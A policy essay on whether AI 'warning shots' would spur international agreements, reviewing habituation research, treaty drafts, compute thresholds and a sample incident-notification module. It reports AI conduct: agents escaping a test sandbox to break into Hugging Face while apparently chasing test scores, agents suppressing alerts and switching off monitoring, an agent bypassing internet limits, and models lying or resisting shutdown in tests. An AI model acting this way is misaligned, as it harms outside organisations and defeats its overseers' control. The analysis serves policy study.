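Attacks on infrastructure tend to draw more public and political attention, and disrupting daily life seems to matter more than technical difficulty. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. The attackers damaged nothing physical, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued and hoarded petrol, and the White House became involved. The 2015 hack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours was more sophisticated but made little lasting impression outside the security community.

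Investigators might also find it easier to trace AI in a cyberattack than in a pathogen. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, partly disrupted a hacking campaign in which an AI agent had done most of the work. But investigators will not always be able to trace AI quickly. Soon after a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, nobody had yet confirmed whether AI had played a part.

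An infrastructure attack would be weakest on surprise and backlash. People expect more hacking, and the natural response is to buy AI for defence. In discussing the 2025 campaign, Anthropic argued that the abilities the attackers had misused were also crucial to defenders. If a hostile state were behind an attack, people would probably be angry at that state.

The researchers conclude that, quite plausibly, no warning shot will bring an adequate response, and that nobody should wait for one. This conclusion suits them because they want a halt now, but their reasoning about attribution and backlash holds up regardless. The larger gap is that they left for later work the economic effects of AI, conflict between great powers over it, and AI systems that act outside human control. The incidents of 2026 were of this last kind.

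### Getting used to it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international ban on building superintelligence, doubt that people will recognise a warning at all. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall people saying around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI system ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in tests, and the two describe the reaction as "a collective shrug". The evidence came from rare cases in contrived experiments, the least alarming form possible. They expect people to treat the next, slightly more competent attempt as old news too, and so on until one succeeds.

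This is habituation. The boiling frog that people usually cite for it is only a story, but climate research offers some experimental evidence on a related point. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the graphs in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for people who saw temperatures, a moderate effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

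Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 398 people, to find out why. They asked participants whether they saw a point at which the pattern changed markedly. The underlying trend was steady in every graph, but 73 per cent of those shown the lake data saw such a point, against 56 per cent of those shown temperatures. People who saw a sudden change also rated the impact higher. The main result held up in a replication with 440 people, in a version with 301 people that added a trend line to the temperature graph, and in a test with 247 people that used real records. The work appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*.

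The participants saw eighty years of data in one sitting, so the experiments show how people read a gradual trend, not how they get used to one while living through it. Applying the results to AI takes a further inference, but they suggest something that people preparing an agreement could try. A benchmark score that rises every few months resembles the temperature graph, while the question "has an AI system broken into an outside organisation without instructions?" resembles the frozen lake. Publishing a short list of such yes-or-no events in advance might make it harder for governments to miss the first one. It would probably help less with the fifth, because the answer would already be yes and people would again be following a rising count.

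Some harms may never cause a crisis that makes agreement possible. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that risk can build up through repeated everyday exchanges with AI systems, each acceptable on its own, and that this gradual development makes the risk harder to recognise and attribute. The paper illustrates this with a scenario and does not claim that it happens in every system. If the paper is right, no shock will draw attention to this kind of harm, and advocates would need a different argument for an agreement about it.

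### Who decides that it was a warning

The essayist Gwern makes a more basic objection in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, which he wrote after Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened users in 2023. He argues that people infer, rather than observe, that an event was a warning shot. By definition nothing terrible happened, so one person sees a narrow escape and another sees a bug that the company has already fixed. Promising to worry when a warning shot comes is therefore circular, because an event counts as one only to people it convinces. A weak system's attempts to manipulate someone will also look clumsy or even funny, and users made memes about Sydney.

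Gwern compares this with industrial accidents. Investigators usually find many earlier faults that staff noticed but ignored because nothing bad had followed, a pattern safety engineers call the normalisation of deviance. Some people likewise take the near misses of the Cold War as proof that the system worked, while others take them as proof of danger.

Evidence suggests that even a deadly disaster would not settle disagreements about AI risk. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people who disagreed about that risk which events would change their minds. The sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at about 0.1 per cent. They would have raised that estimate only to 0.25 per cent after a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, but to 1 per cent if an evaluation team found that an AI system could copy itself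 and avoid being shut down. They may have assumed that governments would respond to a large disaster and so reduce the later danger.

Different people may also worry about different events. A model that copies its own weights would alarm specialists, but a security official might see it as an odd fault that the company caught in time. The same official might take it very seriously if an AI system found unknown flaws in military software.

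Getting people to commit themselves beforehand can break part of Gwern's circle. Analysts in an intelligence agency could write down which three or four developments would indicate a serious danger, so that they can report in a later briefing that two of them have occurred. This takes little effort, and lists of treaty texts and channels tend to leave it out. Such commitments may not hold, though. Campaigners for a pause complain that many safety researchers had regarded deliberate deception by a model as a reason to stop, but that when an experiment at Anthropic showed something close to it, the experts argued over whether this was the case they had meant.

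The same campaigners argue that the public needs preparation as much as governments do. They imagine an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and decides that some patients would be better off dead. Hospitals would report one at a time, with one blaming a power cut and another a software update. Most people would have moved on by the time investigators found the cause. The campaigners think an event alarms people if it confirms a danger they already half believed in.

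### Learning the wrong lesson

Even if people agree that something alarming has happened, Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to draw the wrong conclusion from it. An AI system capable of wiping out humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive will probably come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say that the real danger was bad users, and that they must hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, companies could say that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick.

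Yudkowsky and Soares's main precedent is COVID-19. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about laboratory accidents and about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. A laboratory accident was at least a possible cause of the pandemic. They say this should have been enough to end the riskiest experiments, but such research was still largely unhindered in August 2025. They add that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it, with little coordination among countries. The subject had also become so partisan that it may be harder to deal with now than before the pandemic.

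A shock can also speed up a race. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans worried that a rocket able to carry a satellite could also carry a nuclear warhead. Congress passed a large education act within a year, and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. Sputnik was visceral, sudden and easy to attribute, and it led the United States to compete harder. An AI event might easily have the same effect if it showed what a rival could do rather than what nobody could control.

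Yudkowsky and Soares give the best counterargument to their own pessimism. After September 11, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and saw an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if people inside several governments were ready for it. This supports preparing in advance, but like the PATRIOT Act it is an uncomfortable precedent, and more so because overthrowing Iraq's government did not address the attacks.

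### Whether governments need a disaster

Some advocates of stopping AI development reject the assumption that agreement has to wait for a crisis. They say politicians could usually wait for a disaster like Chernobyl before acting because their own lives were not at stake. But one AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including politicians, and might come without a smaller one first. These advocates therefore want to explain the danger to politicians, who they believe would treat it like the threat of war if they understood it. Concern about AI has grown quickly since the start of 2026, and job losses could create the will to act without any accident.

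Nuclear weapons are the main example, and they support only half of this argument. Governments understood what an atomic bomb would do before anyone had exploded one, but that understanding did not give the United States and the Soviet Union a way to trust each other. After 1945 both countries said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament. They disagreed about details, including who would inspect whom and who would disarm first, and went on to build tens of thousands of warheads.

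There is modest evidence that explanation changes minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how 89 people at an event at Harvard University estimated the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe before and after it. The average estimate rose by six percentage points. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, the average rose by 12 points. The participants had chosen to attend, they answered straight after the event, and nobody had to vote or spend money based on their new opinion. Even so, the result fits the campaigners' view that people can be prepared for a warning before one arrives.

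### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI made its own announcement on 21 July, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the test and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they seemed mainly interested in how the test was scoring them.

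Anthropic then said on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and it disclosed a fourth case in September. Tom's Hardware reports in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that OpenAI's models also reached computer systems belonging to the Australian and Canadian governments. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

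These incidents were far easier to attribute than a pandemic could be, because the developers themselves said that their systems were responsible, within about a week in OpenAI's case. The break-in was also unexpected, at least to the public. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on television that it felt "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). It was also timely, since people could still stop the agents and study what they had done.

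The incidents were not very visceral. They seem to have killed nobody, they interrupted no service that ordinary people depend on, and most of the damage was to data and computers that few people had heard of. They were also only partly sudden. The attack itself took a weekend, but the public learned the full story in instalments over three months, which is how people start to get used to such events. By November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was calling the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents".

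The lesson people drew is harder to judge. Yudkowsky and Soares would have predicted an argument about careless testing, and there was plenty of that. Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and blamed a company culture that put growth before safety. It was OpenAI, the defendant, that described a general problem with AI, replying that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge every major laboratory had identified. The company could also point to better products, as Gwern would have expected. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI said that misaligned outcomes on one internal test had fallen from 18.8 per cent with an earlier model to 3.4 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September. OpenAI also said that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor.

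But some people did connect the breach to extreme risk. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that when Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, he supported it with recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence. He could cite such warnings because people had spent years making them.

### What followed, by date

Companies acted first. On 18 August OpenAI announced it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August it had halted outside hacking tests and stopped some riskier training for several weeks. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing Astra, about six weeks after it had admitted the break-in.

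In September the argument became political. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate queries from both parties. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" added to the pressure.

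OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when an agent in training bypassed a restriction on internet access. The company paused further training and much other work with its most capable models, and later shelved a release planned for October. On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. The same day a non-profit sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, and on 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". Yuqing Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Altman declined to appear. Hawley wanted to make developers liable for damage ("if you break it, you pay for it"), and senators split over whether slowing down would give China the lead.

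Attention to the issue continued into the autumn. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, asking a court to order changes to its business practices and take away the profits from risky ones. By then, American voters had given Democrats control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The figure is weaker evidence of concern about rogue agents than it seems, since people can object to a data centre because of their electricity bill. House members from both parties also founded a caucus to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction, assess the causes and advise Congress.

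### How much to credit to the incidents

The company pauses are the clearest effect. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped specific work because of specific failures, and they probably would not have done so otherwise. The Senate inquiries and the two Californian lawsuits also explicitly concern the break-in.

Linking other developments to the Hugging Face incident would need stronger evidence. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating several AI developers, but Axios, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident. The White House accord followed the break-in, Amodei's essay and another OpenAI incident, and came five weeks before an election. Any of these could have contributed to it, and the companies had their own reasons to prefer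 a voluntary text to a law. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry hold their safety views sincerely, but that commercial interests weigh heavily as cheaper Chinese models catch up. Sceptics can fairly see commercial motives in some of the calls for restraint.

A narrow policy window opened in the United States. By the end of November it had produced inquiries, lawsuits, voluntary promises and draft bills, but no new federal law limiting how companies develop AI. States may move faster, since Democrats also won several governorships.

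There is less evidence of an international effect. The United States and China agreed in late September to set up an incident channel and a dialogue on AI, but their leaders were meeting anyway, and nobody outside the two governments can say how much the break-in contributed. No binding agreement had followed by early October, and in the same week Trump was promising never to "stifle" AI. In November both parties in Congress came to support tighter controls on the chips that American firms sell to China, including a permanent ban on the most advanced ones. Lau and colleagues trace this push mainly to a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia over alleged Chinese intelligence contacts, not to the rogue agents. The push still made a bargain between the two countries less likely. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI now supports the push.

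Neither the US nor the Chinese government wanted to halt dangerous AI advances, and an attack that killed no one did not change that. The obstacle was probably not the lack of a text, because one already existed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, fully set out a proposal for such a halt that would keep today's safe uses of AI.

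The summer's incidents look more useful to someone preparing a smaller module. They exposed a clear gap in notification. AI agents from one country had reached government systems in two others, and what the public learned depended largely on what companies chose to disclose. Chernobyl exposed a similar gap but did far more harm. Washington is already discussing something close to a remedy, as Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand the reporting of safety incidents. A government that already requires such reports at home would give up less by promising to share the serious ones with other countries.

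## Drafting an agreement before it is wanted

In 2026, governments did not use the existing text for a halt, so anyone drafting now first has to settle several questions about what kind of text governments might use.

### Choices that come before the wording

Drafters have to decide how much to put into a single text. A comprehensive treaty lets negotiators trade one concession for another, and some rules work only together. A cap on the size of training runs, for instance, does little if nobody knows where the chips are. But one unacceptable part can sink the whole treaty, as the US rejection of the biological weapons protocol showed in 2001. Splitting the treaty into modules avoids that problem, because governments can adopt a duty to notify while still arguing about limits. But they will probably adopt the easy modules and may then feel they have done enough.

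The parties to a framework convention agree on an aim, a secretariat, regular meetings and a procedure for adding rules, and write the binding limits later in protocols. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, and setting a target date for the first protocol helped. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set no date for adding a way to verify compliance, and began negotiating verification rules only twenty years later.

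The number of countries an agreement needs depends on its purpose. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think the next competitor would probably need a couple of years if both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere. A halt would therefore eventually have to cover nearly every country, whereas a promise to warn each other of incidents would be useful to two governments from the first day.

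Most drafts have no trigger and go unused until a government proposes them. Governments could instead sign an agreement now whose duties begin only when a named event occurs, or an existing institution could write a protocol that its own officials can activate. Wilkinson and colleagues favour the institutional route as a supplement to treaties, because it does not have to wait for states to agree. They suggest that the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI, and that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write procedures for incidents that cross borders. Crossing an agreed red line would activate these procedures. For example, if someone used AI to design a biological weapon, a duty to report the threat would begin.

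The 2025 call for red lines left the wording of such triggers to governments. Its signatories named areas of concern, including child safety and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and asked governments to agree on the lines by the end of 2026. To work as a trigger, a line has to describe something people can check. If the line were "unacceptable risk", people would argue again about whether a warning shot had happened. They would have less to argue about if it were "an AI system has copied itself onto computers its developer does not control", though somebody would still need the authority to decide that this had occurred.

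It also matters who writes the draft. Officials know what their ministers might accept, but they may hesitate to write down a concession that could leak. If an international body already exists, its staff can write something neutral, as the IAEA's staff and visiting experts did before Chernobyl. Outsiders can write whatever they like, but usually nobody with power has agreed to it. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that states could informally discuss a first version at the UN's Global Dialogue. Until states are willing to do that, experts from rival countries could write a text together and each show it privately to officials at home.

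### The fullest drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. According to its introduction, few people had tried to write anything concrete by then. The most detailed text since is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has fifteen articles, most with notes on precedents. The drafters say they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and they call their numbers guesses. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a closely related version that keeps most of the articles but puts different countries in charge.

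Both texts open with a ban. Each party promises not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. Since nobody knows how close to superintelligence is too close, the ban also covers activities that "materially advance" towards it. The drafters define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test. To make the ban depend on limits that people can measure, they presume that anyone who trains an AI system in breach of the treaty's limits, without authorisation, is trying to build superintelligence.

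The main limit is on the number of computing operations used in training. Parties would prohibit any run above 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros) and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance and get approval, but could do smaller runs freely. Companies had already exceeded this ceiling. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took four to five times as many operations. The drafters chose a low figure because developers get more out of the same amount of computing every year. As a precedent, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other powers scrapped warships they already had. The drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training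 it. People could go on using existing models.

The limits are enforceable only if inspectors can find the chips. Under the treaty in If Anyone Builds It, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years of nonstop running to reach the main limit of 10²⁴ operations, but only about a week to reach 10²². Breaking the ban with one small hidden cluster would therefore be very slow, while enforcing the duty to report medium-sized runs would depend more on honesty, informers and luck.

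A new agency would track chips from the factory onwards and halt any production it could not monitor. It would use inspectors, cameras and power measurements inside declared facilities, and operators would have to switch off any chips the agency could not check. Members could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have to give access within 24 hours. Parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

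The drafters would restrict research too. Parties would control or ban work on better training methods, more efficient chips and approaches to AI outside machine learning, and the agency could interview researchers and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on computing alone would soon fail because better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given ability by a factor of three each year. This article may be the hardest for a democracy to adopt, because it would affect what people may publish and teach.

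Countries that stayed out of the treaty would find it very hard to buy AI chips. If credible evidence showed that any state, inside or outside the treaty, was trying to build superintelligence, a party could sabotage the project, seize the hardware or bomb the facility. It should try sanctions and diplomacy first unless the matter was urgent, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. That promise would not bind non-parties, and a non-party whose data centre had been bombed might have nuclear weapons. The drafters justify such attacks as self-defence under the UN Charter, but the Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most lawyers would not call building a data centre an armed attack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave such threats unstated, but they think stating them deters better and lets the parties set conditions on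 the use of force.

Leaving would also be difficult. A government could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

The two texts differ most in who decides:

| Question | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council? | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
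| How does it decide? | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| How does a medium-sized run get approval? | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval, though it can extend the period | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
| Who learns about declared runs? | The agency only, unless it finds a violation | The agency, the United States and China |
| Who can block an amendment? | Any party | Any council member |

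On a fifteen-seat council, the United States and China could be outvoted on the inspection of their own sites, and it is hard to imagine either accepting that. A council of two avoids this problem, but smaller states would have to live under rules they could not change. Because the council approves challenge inspections, requiring consensus also appears to let either country veto an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, and they leave the council open to further members.

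Wilkinson and colleagues say an off-the-shelf agreement should have a fixed core, operating parts that governments can adjust and combine to suit the crisis, and enforcement through existing bodies. Both drafts have the fixed core, and their numbers are easy to adjust, because the agency's head could change a threshold at once for thirty days while the council considered it. They fall short on enforcement, because an AI treaty would have to create a new agency. The IAEA, by contrast, was more than a decade old when governments gave it work under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

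Both groups of drafters expect governments to spread the articles over several treaties, but they disagree about whether to begin with smaller steps. *If Anyone Builds It* advises against doing so, arguing that the situation is already out of hand. Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path that begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Secure lines between officials, confidential yearly disclosures and advance notice of large training runs follow, and limits come only after that. These early stages are probably the most usable part of either document for someone preparing for a shock that alarms governments without convincing them that superintelligence will kill everyone.

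### A text that waited seven years

Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the Montreal Protocol. In their account, a full draft led by the United States was ready years before governments agreed, and this made a faster agreement possible.

The Montreal Protocol amendment on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) took more than seven years to go from proposal to adoption. Two island states, Mauritius and the Federated States of Micronesia, made the first proposal in the spring of 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico followed with their own a few months later. Both groups resubmitted versions of their texts year after year while China, India and others resisted. In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to work together on HFCs. By 2015 India and the European Union had also submitted proposals, and that November governments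 agreed to negotiate an amendment the following year. They adopted it on 15 October 2016.

The Kigali Amendment was agreed without a crisis. HFCs do almost no harm to the ozone layer, and governments wanted to reduce them because they are powerful greenhouse gases. The changes over those seven years were mostly in diplomacy, money for poorer countries and the prospect of substitutes. Unlike the early drafts, the amendment put developing countries into two groups, with most freezing their use from 2024 and India and several others from 2028. Kigali is therefore evidence for putting a text before governments at every annual meeting, so that opponents have to answer it and eventually write their own. It is much weaker evidence for writing a draft and holding it back until a crisis. Kigali also depended on an existing protocol with regular meetings and a fund, and AI has nothing comparable.

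### Which regime to draft for

Anyone drafting an agreement has to assume some kind of international order, and people disagree about which kind could work. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager compared the possibilities in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024) and tried to find the weaknesses in each.

Under non-proliferation, the countries that already have advanced AI agree on rules for its use and keep it from spreading to others. This approach has the strongest precedent, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the leading states give up little because they keep their lead. It requires little inspection, since tracking goods across borders is easier than watching what happens inside a country. However, the excluded states would resent it, and companies that want to sell to them would try to weaken it. It also does nothing about competition among the members, so it is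 enough only if the members lose the incentive to take dangerous risks as the technology matures.

Under verified limits, everyone accepts a cap on development and lets others check compliance. This approach addresses dangers that come from development itself. Both MIRI drafts use it and add non-proliferation for outsiders. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They discount the Biological Weapons Convention because nuclear weapons served the same purpose better, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because the United States withdrew once missile defence began to look practical. Scher and colleagues cite limits on warships and nuclear warheads, but the signatories kept large fleets and arsenals. Few technologies have ever met the conditions Emery-Xu and colleagues set, so the lack of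 precedent is weaker evidence against a cap than it seems. A cap could also hold rivals close together just below a breakthrough, which would make cheating more tempting.

An international monopoly would put the most advanced AI under the control of one international body. In 1946 an American government committee proposed such a monopoly for nuclear energy in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, because the committee did not believe inspections alone could provide security. The plan failed. With a monopoly on AI, the body would not need to examine every country's training runs, but a state that captured it would gain enormous power. Emery-Xu and colleagues also name a fourth outcome that nobody would have to negotiate, in which a single country or company gets so far ahead that it sets the rules.

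They conclude that it is too early to choose, and recommend work that would be useful under any of the three negotiated regimes. Governments can study how existing institutions might take on AI and how small agreements grow, as when the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, went from a G7 initiative to 40 members. Governments can also prepare to track advanced chips and require sellers to know their customers. Clauses creating a chip register and a duty to notify others of incidents are worth drafting before anyone has chosen a regime. The register, for example, would help a non-proliferation regime track where chips went, help inspectors under a cap find them, and help a monopoly control the supply.

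### A one-page notification module

The Early Notification Convention of 1986 has ten working articles before its closing clauses. A version for AI incidents could fit on a page:

1. Scope. This agreement applies to any serious incident that involves an AI system under a party's jurisdiction or control and that has affected, or may affect, another state. An incident is serious if an AI system (a) enters outside computers without its operator's instruction, (b) runs, or may be running, where its operator cannot stop it, or (c) gives substantial help to an attack on critical infrastructure or to the making of a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.
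2. Notification. The party shall notify the affected states and the secretariat at once, and no later than 24 hours after its authorities learn of the incident.
3. Other incidents. Parties may also report near misses and incidents in military systems.
4. Secretariat. The secretariat shall pass on each notification to all parties at once.
5. Content. The party shall state the time and nature of the incident, the system and its developer, the presumed cause, whether the incident continues, which computers or services it reached, how others can detect it, and what the party has done. It shall send updates until the incident ends. It need not disclose model weights, source code or training methods. Recipients shall protect what the sender gives in confidence.
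6. Consultation. The party shall answer an affected state's further questions promptly.
7. Contact points. Each party shall name an authority that others can reach at any hour.
8. Domestic reporting. Each party shall require developers and operators to report serious incidents to that authority in time for it to comply with clause 2.
9. Assistance. On request, the secretariat shall help a party without the necessary expertise find out whether an incident has affected it.
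10. Start and review. Parties shall apply this agreement provisionally from signature. It enters into force when three states have consented to it, and the parties shall review clause 1 every year.

Clause 1 differs most from the 1986 convention, which lists facilities and activities such as reactors, waste stores and the transport of nuclear fuel. An AI system has no fixed site, so the module lists events instead. The words "without its operator's instruction" exclude deliberate espionage, because no government will report its own hackers. The nuclear powers likewise kept weapons accidents out of the binding duty to report in 1986. Clause 3, like Article 3 of the convention, allows voluntary reports.

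The convention requires notification "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours. Clause 2 sets one, but it runs only from when a government learns of the incident. OpenAI did not announce its agents' attack on Hugging Face until eight days after it ended, and no treaty could have produced a warning before the company knew. The clause might have done more for Australia and Canada, whose government systems OpenAI's models had reached. Even then, the US government could have warned them only if OpenAI had told it, so much of the module's value depends on clause 8, which has no counterpart in the convention. In the United States, that clause would probably need legislation, such as the bill that Representative Trahan is reworking.

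Clause 5 follows Article 5 of the convention almost item by item, but replaces details about the weather and the height of the release with signs that others can use to detect the intrusion. The exemption for weights and code is meant to address China's expected objection to outside access. Two governments acting alone could drop clauses 4 and 9 and notify each other directly. Clause 10 copies a useful feature of the convention, which needed only three states to take effect and did so a month after governments adopted it.

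The module is weaker than the text it is based on in one respect. Neither provides for inspections, but radioactive fallout reveals an accident that a government has not reported, as it did when Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The victim of an intrusion may never learn that an AI system was responsible, or whose it was, so a government could quite possibly stay silent without being found out.

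### How drafts fail

Many drafts fail because no government wants to propose them. In the 1990s, lawyers, scientists and doctors who opposed nuclear weapons wrote a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, with detailed rules for dismantling warheads and checking compliance. Costa Rica, which has no nuclear weapons, circulated it at the UN in 1997. Twenty years later, 122 states adopted a much shorter treaty banning nuclear weapons, which left most of the verification for later, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. No government has yet sponsored the AI drafts. Before polishing the wording further, the drafters would do well to find one official in each of the two essential capitals who is willing to say which articles are impossible.

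Other drafts have a powerful government behind them and fail because only one side wrote them. The United States turned the Acheson–Lilienthal proposals into the Baruch Plan and presented it to the UN in June 1946. Under the plan, America would have kept its bombs until international control was working, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb, wanted a ban first and controls afterwards. It saw the American order of steps, which Washington considered prudent, as a way to preserve an American monopoly. The MIRI texts treat the two powers more evenly, but make demands that a Chinese or American co-author might have rejected immediately. Developers would have to show inspectors all their training code and hand over copies of the trained model on request, which is close to what Wilkinson and colleagues say China cannot accept. American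 companies would probably object just as strongly.

A draft can also be ready for the wrong crisis, like the protocol that could not have stopped the anthrax letters. The MIRI texts address the fear that superintelligence is near. After an epidemic started with a chatbot's help, ministers would more likely ask who can use such models and who sells synthetic DNA. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would also reduce misuse and other risks, so governments could support it without worrying about superintelligence. That is true, but a government worried mainly about misuse has less drastic options and would probably try those first. Drafting several short modules, each for a different kind of incident, would make it more likely that one fits.

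## Keeping a draft agreement up to date

The fourth premise of the preparation argument, that work done now will still be usable when the shock comes, holds for some parts of a draft but not others. Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment seven years after the first proposals for it, and the chemicals named in those proposals were still the right ones. A limit on AI training written seven years before its adoption would probably be useless.

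Draft agreements go out of date as technology, politics and evidence change. New AI methods can leave a threshold or definition covering the wrong systems. Governments change, and so do their priorities and even the terms they use. New evidence may also show that a different danger needs an agreement more than the one the draft addresses.

### How fast a compute threshold ages

A compute threshold uses the number of operations in a training run as a rough measure of how capable the model will be. This relationship changes over time because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the number needed falls by a factor of g each year, a model that takes C operations today will take C/gᵗ after t years. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations now will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years if g is 3, and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ if g is 6. In the second case,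 a ban on runs above 10²⁵ would no longer stop anyone from building it.

People usually quote a factor of 3 per year for algorithmic progress, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), that study covered models from 2012 to 2023 and looked mainly at pre-training, the long first stage of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three separate estimates between about 3 and 4.

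Newer estimates are higher and less certain. For models from 2023 to 2025, MIRI tracked the least computing used to reach each level of a benchmark index, and got a factor of 16 or 60 depending on how it averaged the results. It expects about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10 in its newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The published estimates it collected range from 1.1 to 300. All these estimates depend on small sets of models, whose training totals are often guesses, and on benchmarks that developers may have trained their models to pass.

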